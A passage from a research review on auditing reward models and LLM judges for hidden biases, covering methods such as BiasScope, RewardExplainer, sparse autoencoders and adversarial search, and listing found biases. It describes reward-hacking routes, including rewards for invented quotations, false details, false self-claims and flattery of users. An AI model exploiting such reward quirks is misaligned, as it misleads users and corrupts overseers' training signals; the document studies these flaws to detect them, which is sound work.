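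Length is harder to rule out. In a test on RewardBench, adding biases to the worse responses raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's error from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it also lengthened the responses from 183 tokens to 241 on average. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten responses back to about their original length, the error fell to 27.9%. Mistral-7B's error rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after the cut. Truncation therefore removed most of the increase for both models. Lai and colleagues stress that some of the increase remained, whereas the error dropped below its original level when they truncated responses that the teacher had rewritten only to be longer. Cutting off the end of a response can make it worse in other ways, so the test can't show how much of the effect was due to length, but length may well account for a large part of it.

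### How much the judge's explanations help

The prompt for the second explanation, in step 3, states which answer the judge chose and asks for a clear and specific defence, without telling the judge that it made a mistake. Lai and colleagues expected that a judge defending faulty reasoning would make further errors and so reveal more of its biases. They ran the loop with and without the second explanation, and including it raised the number of biases found from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43 to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These gains are small compared with the effect of changing the teacher. Both versions of the loop included the judge's original reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what the teacher could have found from the responses alone.

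Other research gives reason to doubt judges' explanations of their own choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of responses, dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first response by 71 percentage points, yet its written reasons never mentioned the dates. Two of the six judges mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of cases when comparing factual answers, but in 0% and 5% of cases when comparing creative writing.

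Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this kind of problem rationalization bias, where a judge gives plausible explanations that cite features which did not cause its verdict. One remedy they tested requires the judge to write notes on each response, with quoted evidence, before it states any preference, and then to score from those notes without changing them. They report that this made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. In BiasScope, by contrast, the judge writes its second explanation after it has chosen and has to justify that choice.

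An unfaithful explanation probably does more to hide real biases than to create false ones. If the judge credits its choice to a feature that had no influence, adding that feature to the JudgeBench answers should not raise the error much, and step 6 has a fair chance of rejecting it. But if the judge never mentions the real cause, the teacher has to notice it unaided by comparing the two responses. (Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels about the author and the date, and judges may be more open about features of the text itself.)

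The teacher's prompt also shapes what the teacher finds. It asks whether a "cognitive bias" caused the mistake, and many of the answers are terms from human psychology, such as "moral licensing" and "confirmation bias". These are harder to edit into a response than "three spaces in each gap". In a separate experiment, Lai and colleagues replaced the starting list with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round on three judges. The new biases were mostly about detail, complexity and style, and almost none were social. The lists for all three judges included length bias, with a definition copied word for word from the example in the teacher's prompt, even though the prompt told the teacher not to reuse the example. Length probably does sway these judges, but the prompt had already given the teacher that bias.

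### Training a separate model to explain rewards

A scalar reward model can't explain its scores. For RewardExplainer, He and colleagues therefore train a second language model, the explainer, to do so. The explainer is given a prompt and two responses and told which response the reward model scored higher. It then writes a few short explanations, called mechanisms, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

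Training has two stages. First, the explainer learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. This teaches it what an explanation should look like, but GPT-4o's explanations are only guesses about why the reward model scores responses as it does. The second stage uses the reward model itself to check the guesses.

Write yᴴ for the higher-scoring response, yᴸ for the lower-scoring one and m for the behaviour that an explanation describes. The explanation passes the two-way test if both of these hold:

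R(x, yᴸ with m added) − R(x, yᴸ) > 0

R(x, yᴴ with m removed) − R(x, yᴴ) < 0

Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in yᴴ and absent or much weaker in yᴸ. It also picks out phrases of up to five words that show where the behaviour occurs. The rewriter edits around those phrases and changes as little else as possible.

One example from He and colleagues tests the explanation about answering directly with the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring response began by describing cattle as mammals and only later addressed whether they fly. When the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scoring response opened with the fact that cattle can't fly. When the rewriter moved this to the end of the response's explanation, the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation about directness passes,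 but the first edit changed more than directness. The original lower-scoring response was muddled and even suggested that cattle have wings, so the new opening also made it clearer and more accurate. That may be why the first change in reward was about twice the size of the second.

To turn these tests into training data, He and colleagues took 4,000 pairs of responses and had the explainer write four sets of explanations for each. They removed duplicates and tested what was left. For each pair, the explanations that passed both tests form the chosen set M⁺, and an equal number that did not pass both form the rejected set M⁻. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the explainer to minimize

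−log σ( β [ log π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺) − log π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻) ] )

Here π(M) is the probability that the explainer writes the set M for this pair, π₀(M) is that probability before the second stage began, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the explanations that passed become more likely, relative to those that failed, than they were at the start of the stage. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the explainer near its starting point. The failed explanations usually look reasonable, so the explainer learns from them which plausible-sounding reasons do not affect this particular reward model.

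### More than half of the explanations still fail

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows the results for FsfairX, the scalar reward model that strongly preferred bold text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The explainer is Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The first row shows results for an earlier method, in which GPT-4o picks three attributes for each pair from a fixed list.

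| Source of the explanations | Adding raises reward (%) | Removing lowers reward (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.44 | 28.33 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o | 45.64 | 43.51 | 35.57 |
| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 45.00 | 42.46 | 32.33 |
| Explainer after DPO | 65.33 | 58.55 | 48.44 |

After the first stage, the explainer does slightly worse than GPT-4o, as expected of a model trained to imitate it. Training on the test results then adds 16 points, which puts the small explainer well ahead of GPT-4o. The advantage is smaller for the other two reward models that He and colleagues studied. With the same Qwen3-4B explainer, the success rate on both tests was 41.43% for one, against 35.00% with GPT-4o, and 42.86% for the other, against 38.11%. For the latter, they repeated the training with three random seeds, and the improvement was statistically significant each time.

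With a success rate of 48.44%, a single explanation from RewardExplainer is more likely to fail than to pass. The tests are also lenient, because a reward change of any size in the right direction counts. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests by chance. An auditor should therefore treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it with the two edits before relying on it.

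A correct explanation can still fail if the rewriter makes a poor edit, or if the behaviour helps only in combination with something the other response lacks. He and colleagues had two language models grade the edits for a different reward model, and the average grades were above 9 out of 10. Poor editing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although one of the two graders had also written the edits.

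A more likely reason, which another of their measurements suggests, is that two responses usually differ in many ways, and an explanation can describe a real difference that has little to do with the score. They gave a language model one explanation and the two responses, without the rewards, and asked which response should score higher if that explanation were the only criterion. For FsfairX, the language model chose the response with the higher reward 91.56% of the time. So the explanations nearly always describe something that the higher-scoring response has more of, but about half the time, changing that feature does not shift the reward as predicted in both directions.

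An explanation that passes both tests does not necessarily describe a bias, because a reward model should prefer some behaviours. He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered those that remained. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, this left six patterns, including a preference for responses that restate what the user has just said. The disagreement shows that the reward model ranked the pair wrongly according to the human label, but not that the behaviour in the explanation caused the mistake. An explanation that describes a good feature of a bad response can pass both tests, so the final filter still depends on GPT-5.5's judgement of quality.

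### What each pipeline needs

BiasScope needs pairs with a known better response, both to find mistakes and to confirm biases. This works well for mathematics or programming. It would be much harder for prompts about political opinions, where Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces, because those prompts have no answer key. RewardExplainer can explain a reward without knowing which response is better. It needs human preferences only at the end, to identify cases where the reward model may be wrong, and these preferences are easier to get than objectively correct answers.

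BiasScope also needs a scorer that can write explanations. An auditor could adapt it to a scalar reward model by having the teacher compare the responses directly, but that would remove the explanations, which are supposed to guide the search. RewardExplainer needs a numeric score, because a judge that only names a winner would often give the same verdict before and after a small edit, and the test would then miss any effect the edit had.

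BiasScope trains no model, but its final test takes a lot of computing. For each candidate, the teacher rewrites 620 answers and the judge compares 620 pairs, so the 48 biases kept for Qwen2.5-1.5B required nearly 30,000 rewrites, not counting those for candidates that failed. RewardExplainer needs more work in advance. Training a Qwen3 explainer takes about three and a half hours on one A100 processor, and a commercial model must also rewrite responses for thousands of pairs. The trained explainer can then suggest reasons for a new pair without any rewriting, though confirming each reason still takes two edits. Because the training data reflects one reward model's reactions, an auditor who switches to a different reward model would need to collect new test results and train again.

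## Can biases be found from preference data, internal features or adversarial examples?

In the pipelines described so far, a language model reads scored responses or a judge's explanations and guesses what influenced the outcome. An auditor can also start from the preference data used to train a reward model, the model's internal activity, or responses designed to make it fail. A language model usually still describes the results in words afterward.

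### What annotators rewarded

Sharma and colleagues ran a regression on preference pairs using features they chose in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regression but learns the features from the data.

An audit of preference data can separate measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is any way the two responses in a pair tend to differ. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts which response annotators chose. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, a reward model cannot learn from the labels whether annotators prefer formal responses.

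The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and subtracting one vector from the other represents how the pair differs. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from a small set of features. Movva and colleagues use 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for an average pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5 mini applies that description to 300 other pairs, marking which response fits it better. The feature stays in the analysis only if these marks correlate significantly with its actual values.
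3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices.

For feature j, with value zⱼ and a difference in word count ℓ between responses A and B, the regression is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼ zⱼ + γ ℓ)

where σ is the logistic function. Including ℓ keeps the well-known preference for length from showing up in every other feature. The coefficient βⱼ is hard to read directly, so they convert it into a change in win rate at constant length.

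Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven widely used datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may be the main influence on the labels for those questions and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
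| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16 |
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20 |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3 | 11 |

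The numbers do not show which of these preferences are faults. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but users overwhelmingly chose the alternatives, which were often unsafe. The Community Alignment annotators seem to have disliked the responses that mentioned sustainability because it had nothing to do with what the user asked. Hostility to the subject is unlikely to be the main cause, since three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

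For some features, there is also no single right preference. Community Alignment annotators strongly prefer bullet points to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% of them prefer paragraphs. Flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Many developers mix these datasets and so train on contradictory signals.

The descriptions capture much, but not all, of what is in the labels. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features average 0.672 and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averages 0.766. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so about a third of what a reward model can learn from these datasets has no description yet. Their method still found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse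 Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025), which prompts a language model to compress preference data into written principles.

### Patterns that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns, but the model reads the texts without their labels, so it can't tell which response won. It must write each proposal as a true-or-false expression that a computer can run, such as a threshold on length or a count of list items. The program evaluates every expression on the whole dataset, tests its association with the labels, and repeats the test on held-out data. No language model has to decide whether a response has the attribute, which removes one source of error.

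They developed this for text classifiers and then applied the discovery stage to RewardBench 2, the reward-model benchmark that Skywork-V2-8B once topped. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure, mainly the length and formatting of rejected responses, rather than particular words. In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning the odds of one of the two labels were 161 times as high when such a refusal was present. A teacherly opening phrase predicted the label in Math, and Markdown headers predicted it in Factuality.

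None of the 95 candidates survived in the Precise_IF subset, which concerns following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't tell whether the subset has no surface patterns or only patterns that their expressions can't capture. The expressions are limited in the other subsets too, because a preference for flattery or for a certain style of argument is hard to write as a one-line rule.

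These results show that a reward model could get credit on some subsets of the RewardBench 2 test set by following a surface rule, but not that any reward model does so, because the experiment didn't use one. The paper therefore goes too far in presenting them as a recovery of known reward-model biases.

### Why a pattern in the data is not yet a bias

The rest of Ravuru and Srivastava's study shows that a model may not rely on a pattern even when it is strong in the training data. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both learned from the same dataset, in which the pipeline had found ten patterns. GPT-4o then edited examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and Ravuru and Srivastava measured whether the classifier became less confident in the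 label associated with that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data.

A pattern in preference data is a correlation between an attribute and being preferred. It doesn't establish that R(A) > 0 for a model trained on the data, because the model may have learned something that usually accompanies the attribute or found a better way to predict the same labels.

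Movva and colleagues similarly caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices and may not have caused them, though they point out that a model can learn a feature either way. For refusals, they also tested the effect on a model. A reward model trained on LMArena data chose correctly in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety cases, where guessing would get 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the other subsets. This experiment is much better evidence than the correlation because it changed the data and measured the effect, although it covers one feature and one small reward model.

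A reward model can also have a bias that an analysis of its preference data would miss. A set of 32 features meant to summarize a whole dataset could easily leave out a pattern as rare as the few list-favoring pairs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The bias may also predate the preference data, since developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies this inheritance.

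### Nameable features inside a reward model

A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Sparse autoencoders first became popular as a way to separate this activity into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild the activity from a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. With this limit, many of the features each respond to one recognizable thing.

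Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build this into a reward model called SARM. They start with a Llama 3 model and train a sparse autoencoder on the activity at its middle layer, using 50 million text sequences. Then they discard the later layers and calculate the reward directly from the features. If h is the model's activity at the last token of the response, then

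z = TopK(W(h − b))

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

W and b come from the autoencoder, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The version with eight billion parameters has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active. Ordinary training on preference pairs sets the weights wᵢ and adjusts the layers below the autoencoder, while the autoencoder stays fixed.

Each feature's contribution to a reward is wᵢzᵢ, which an auditor can read off without any rewriting. To name the features, Zhang, Shi and colleagues record the texts that activate each one and ask GPT-4o what they have in common. Feature 58353, for instance, responds to calculations and programming and has a weight of about +0.0008. Feature 60427 responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The researchers also check whether a feature's activity is associated with human preferences. An auditor could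 look for features that the model rewards but people do not prefer, which would be good candidates for biases.

The feature labels are less exact than the arithmetic. GPT-4o's explanation of feature 58353 also mentions "narrative elements" with a technical theme, which the short label leaves out, so a developer who concludes from the label that the model rewards programming could be partly wrong. The larger limitation for auditing is that SARM is a new reward model with a different structure, so training one doesn't show what is wrong with an existing model.

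*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise builds a new scorer. It finds the features in an ordinary language model that are active more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse. It takes the top 128 in each direction and trains a small network on how strongly a response matches them. The method needs only about a thousand labeled pairs, but the network's score is no longer a simple sum of the features.

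### An attempt on a finished model

Logan Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the technique to an existing reward model with about seven billion parameters, trained on part of HH-RLHF. The autoencoders gave 32,000 features for each of six layers. Removing every feature one at a time would have been slow, so Riggs used an approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to matter most for the reward, then removed those individually. He did this on the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reward.

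Several of the features suggested biases, which he tested with short prompts. The reward model penalized web addresses so heavily that an answer with a link scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It also penalized "I don't know". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" around a correct answer raised its reward. When a user disputed a correct answer, telling the user they were right earned a much higher reward than standing by the answer.

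Removing the features responsible reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. With web addresses, a gap remained even after Riggs removed the five most important features. The model apparently spreads a single preference over many features, so an auditor who finds only a few of them has a correct but incomplete account. Riggs had little hope of finding unwanted features across a large dataset with this set-up, because it had missed some of the features that affected the reward. The reward model was also weak, so its crude preferences may not be typical.

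A reader of the post asked whether one could get the same results by looking at high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common and testing the guess with edits. Riggs had not made that comparison. Wang and colleagues later automated essentially this procedure, which needs no access to the model's internals. Riggs's reply does identify a use for features, though. Someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may also delete the final full stop without noticing, and the features would show this second change. That could help with the side effects of rewriting that Reber and colleagues found.

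### Searching for responses that the model misranks

Another option is to skip the explanation at first and look for clear mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start from a pair in which y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. They look for a new version of either response, y₊′ or y₋′, that people would still put in the same class but that reverses the ranking:

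R(x, y₊′) < R(x, y₋)  or  R(x, y₋′) > R(x, y₊)

They look for a good response that the reward model scores below a known bad one, or a bad response that it scores above a known good one.

One method finds good responses with low scores by steering a language model trained to give good responses. At each step, the reward model scores the response so far with each of the language model's most probable next tokens added, and the search favors the token with the lowest score. A further term in the calculation is meant to keep the text fluent. Because the language model supplies every option, the response should stay acceptable while its reward falls. To find bad responses with high scores, the method uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and favors the tokens that raise the reward.

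A weakness of the method is that it uses the reward model to score partial responses, although the model was trained to score finished ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an approximation because estimating the reward of every possible ending would take too much computation.

The search was tested on reward models based on Mistral 7B and trained on two harmlessness datasets. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether each new response still belonged to its class, good or bad. The search found good responses with falsely low scores more effectively than random changes or a method that prompts a language model to vary listed attributes. For bad responses with falsely high scores, the simpler methods did about as well. This may be because a language model can try familiar ways of disguising a harmful answer without knowing anything about the reward model, while it is much harder to guess what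 would make a particular reward model give a low score to a good answer.

### Scoring every possible token

A search of this kind can always miss something. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoid this by using a set of responses small enough to test completely. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. This took about 128,000 scores for a reward model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. They tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the original RewardBench.

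In one small Gemma model, "love" appears near the top of the list in several spellings, together with "wonder", "hope" and "joy". The bottom has slurs and words for violent crimes, but also words for groups of people, including a term for Black people that scored −9.25. Christian and colleagues found similarly low scores for other groups when they extended the search to longer phrases. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be the cause. Offensive text often mentions these groups, so a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of them.

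The rankings differed sharply between reward models, even between models from the same developer. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens. Developers who treat reward models that rank highly on benchmarks as interchangeable therefore take a risk that they cannot see from the scores.

The search is complete only for a very narrow question. A vocabulary of 128,000 allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues had to use an incomplete search for longer phrases. Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how results from this prompt extend to what people really ask. The results also depend on the prompt's wording. The models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this. A low score for a group's name is a good reason to test full-length responses that mention the group, but it can't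 replace that test.

### From one failure to a general description

An individual failure is easy to verify. Anyone with the prompt, the two responses and their rewards can see that the ranking is wrong, provided it is clear which response is better. The check doesn't require estimating an average, and it involves no rewriter whose side effects could have produced the result.

It is hard to tell which general bias a single failure reflects. In the small Gemma model, "pathologist" received exactly the same score, −9.25, as the term for Black people. The model might penalize medical words, words related to death, names of professions or rare words in general, and a single score is consistent with all of these. A full-length response is harder to interpret because any of its hundreds of words may matter. Responses found by reward-guided search are harder still, because the search chooses each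 token for its effect in one particular context. The low reward may therefore depend on a combination that no short description covers, and adding any one part of it to other responses might have no effect.

Pathmanathan and Huang add the misranked responses that their search finds to the training data, so they don't need a description of the bias. However, they tested whether the retrained model was more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling, four categories that they had named themselves rather than found through the search.

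One could collect many adversarial examples, have a language model propose what they share, and test each proposal on new counterfactual pairs. The first two steps resemble what BiasScope does with a judge's mistakes, and the third is the main experiment in the evolutionary search. Adversarial examples would then be a source of hypotheses, useful mainly because ordinary sampling may never produce responses like them.

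| Route | Access needed | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search over attributes | Rewards for chosen responses | Descriptions with measured effects | Topics nobody listed; attributes that need major edits |
| Mistakes of an LLM judge (BiasScope) | The judge's verdicts and explanations; pairs with a known better answer | Named biases with the added error | Questions without a correct answer |
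| Trained explainer (RewardExplainer) | Rewards for thousands of edited pairs | Reasons for one pair's scores | Features that both responses share |
| Features of preference data | Preference pairs; no reward model | Descriptions with a change in win rate | Rare patterns; biases from pretraining |
| Rules that a program can check | Labeled pairs; no reward model for discovery | Executable rules with odds ratios | Anything that depends on meaning |
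| Sparse autoencoder in the model | Weights and internal activity | Named features with their effect on the reward | Preferences spread over many features |
| Reward-guided search | Rewards for partial responses; a language model's token probabilities | Single misranked responses | The general rule behind a failure |
| Scoring every token | Rewards and the full vocabulary | A complete ranking of one-token answers | Everything that takes more than one token |

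## What kinds of failure have these audits found?

Most of the failures found so far concern how a response looks or sounds, such as its spacing, length or confident tone. Fewer concern what it says, such as invented facts or tips for getting away with misconduct. Pipelines discovered some of these failures without anyone naming the attribute in advance. Others come from designed tests, in which researchers chose a suspected attribute and measured its effect. These tests provide most of the evidence on sycophancy, overconfidence and demographic bias.

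### Seventeen candidates from one reward model

Wang and colleagues compiled the most detailed list of discoveries, all from Skywork-V2-8B. The table gives the lowest and highest results from the three rewriters on the final test set. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The last column shows whether the rise in reward and the judge's dislike were statistically significant, which requires the effect to hold with at least two of the three rewriters.

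| Kind | Topic of the prompts | What the rewriter adds | Bias strength | Judge win rate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Politics | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Form | Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.50 | Reward only |
| Form | TikTok ideas | Long bullets or paragraphs in place of short lines | 0.27 to 6.37 | 0.18 to 0.33 | Judge only |
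| Padding | Python debugging | Notes on assumptions in the code's documentation | 0.26 to 0.77 | 0.35 to 0.50 | Neither |
| Padding | AI consciousness | Short explanations in parentheses | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 | Both |
| Padding | AI consciousness | Terms from cognitive psychology | 0.24 to 2.22 | 0.21 to 0.29 | Judge only |
| Padding | Politics | A sentence on what would change its view | 1.71 to 3.08 | 0.33 to 0.59 | Reward only |
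| Padding | TikTok ideas | A silent or natural-sound version of each idea | 0.01 to 3.06 | 0.42 to 0.51 | Reward only |
| Stock advice | Conspiracy theories | A suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Both |
| Stock advice | Unethical behavior | A checklist for reporting the behavior | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 | Both |
| False content | Made-up events | An uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Both |
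| False content | Made-up events | A claim to have run a search, with findings | 0.19 to 2.68 | 0.34 to 0.56 | Neither |
| Claim about itself | AI consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Both |
| Claim about itself | Politics | An opening claim to be objective and unbiased | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | Both |
| Agreement | Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | Both |
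| Agreement | Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 | Both |
| Misconduct | Unethical behavior | Common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | Both |

Ten of the 17 were significant on both counts. The sorting into kinds is approximate, and some entries are more clearly faults than others. "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge had no preference, so this looks like a harmless quirk. It is less clear whether favoring the suggestion to see a mental health professional is a fault. The suggestion raised the reward by at least 2.46 with every rewriter, the highest minimum in the table. In one pair, the user was convinced that Tupac was alive and hiding in Cuba, and the rewriter added the suggestion to a bare refusal. Many people would find that condescending, though in some conversations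 it would be good advice.

### Spacing, bold text and lists

The preference for triple spaces, which the pipeline found on political prompts, extends to other topics. The average effect was positive on 13 of the 20 topics, though on two of those it was too small to distinguish from zero. Triple spaces raised the reward by more than 1 on moral dilemmas, medical advice and questions about the assistant's consciousness, and lowered it by more than 1 on mathematics problems, simple webpages and Python debugging. Nobody has yet explained why the effect varies this way. Wang and colleagues observe that conversational prompts calling for plain text usually showed the bias, but triple spaces lowered the reward by 2.34 on short explanations of a scientific concept, which are also plain text.

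Wang and colleagues got the figures for seven common formatting features from a test they designed to check their method against earlier research. Each figure is the average change in Skywork-V2-8B's reward when a rewriter adds the feature.

| Feature | 512 mixed prompts | 64 how-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italic | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Link | −0.84 | −0.10 |
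| Affirmative tone | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Lists have almost no average effect on the mixed prompts. On the how-to prompts, the 2.30 gap corresponds to a predicted preference of about 91% for the version with a list.

Skywork-V2-8B penalizes emojis on both sets of prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test, the two scalar models also penalized emojis, but the LLM judge did not.

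### Length, detail and padding

Audits of LLM judges most often find a bias toward extra detail. When Lai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, "explanation bias", a preference for answers that explain more, raised its error rate from 36.7% to 45.1%. "Educational value bias" raised it to 45.7%, and length bias to 43.5%.

The size of such effects depends on the subject. Adding elaboration to wrong answers raised Qwen3-8B's error from 35.8% to 54.4% on reasoning questions, but only from 27.9% to 30.4% on mathematics. Averaged over all seven judges and their biases, however, mathematics had the largest increase in error of the four subjects, at 11.1 percentage points.

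Other biases on BiasScope's lists are preferences for particular kinds of answer. "Novelty bias" is a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information, and "exact match bias" is a preference for wording copied from the source text, even when another answer is equally good. "Formatting bias" raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.6% to 40.5%.

Biases found in a small judge can also cause errors in larger ones. Lai and colleagues took ten biases from Qwen2.5-1.5B, their smallest judge, and used them to build a harder benchmark called JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original benchmark to 74.7% on the new one. The error rate of Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most robust of the five large judges tested, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. These increases overstate the effect of a typical edit, because Lai and colleagues kept only pairs that another judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer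 came first. They then checked these pairs by hand and removed those in which the two answers agreed.

RewardExplainer found similar tendencies in a scalar reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 response pairs that the model scored, He and colleagues derived six mechanisms that might lead to reward hacking. They illustrate all six with one question, in which a user says a model's accuracy was 68% and should now be around 70%, then asks what performance to expect. The plain answer is "around 70%".

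| Mechanism | What it adds to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | A second sentence that repeats the figure |
| Polished prestige style | More formal wording for the same claim |
| Contextual mirroring | The user's own earlier figure of 68% |
| Scope broadening | A remark about other metrics, which the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | "Should expect" in place of "can expect" |
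| Quantified uncertainty | A confidence level of 80 to 90%, with no basis given |

He and colleagues discovered these mechanisms rather than choosing them in advance, but they don't report an average effect on the reward for any of the six. In a separate analysis, they summarized the explanations for 100 pairs as 15 broad preferences of the same reward model. One is for direct answers with little digression, and another is for answers that add background beyond the question. Both may be real if the reward model favors different qualities for different prompts, but then each description is incomplete unless it includes when the preference applies.

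None of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidates is a plain preference for length. Their search was unlikely to find one because they instructed the rewriter to keep the length about the same. Evidence on length in recent reward models has to come from a designed test. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B.

Fein and colleagues took school mathematics questions and collected an incorrect answer (184 words on average) and a correct answer (171 words on average) to each. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words without changing the result. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

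All five reward models failed this test, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the answers had ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can create the opposite bias. An audit that checks only for a preference for long answers would miss that bias.

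### False details and misplaced confidence

In their search, Wang and colleagues found the preference for invented quotations on prompts about events that never happened. They suspected it was a special case of something broader, so they wrote a new attribute by hand that asked the rewriter to add specific details about the fictitious event that were false but not overtly wrong. They also told the rewriter not to change whether the response refused or complied.

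Adding the false details raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 2.52 on average (95% interval ±0.51), but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. The effect is about twice that of the quotation alone, so a pipeline can find a real bias and still describe it too narrowly. Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models with this preference may be one reason language models become more convincing during RLHF without becoming more accurate. They did not train a policy to check this.

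Two of the discoveries concern what an assistant claims about itself. Claiming to learn continuously from interactions raised the reward by 0.57 to 0.95, but the judge preferred responses with this claim in only about 12% of pairs. The claim is false for an assistant whose weights stay fixed during use. Opening with a promise of objective analysis without personal or political bias raised the reward slightly more. The judge rejected this opening less often, perhaps because it sounds harmless, but a reward model cannot check such a promise from the text of one response.

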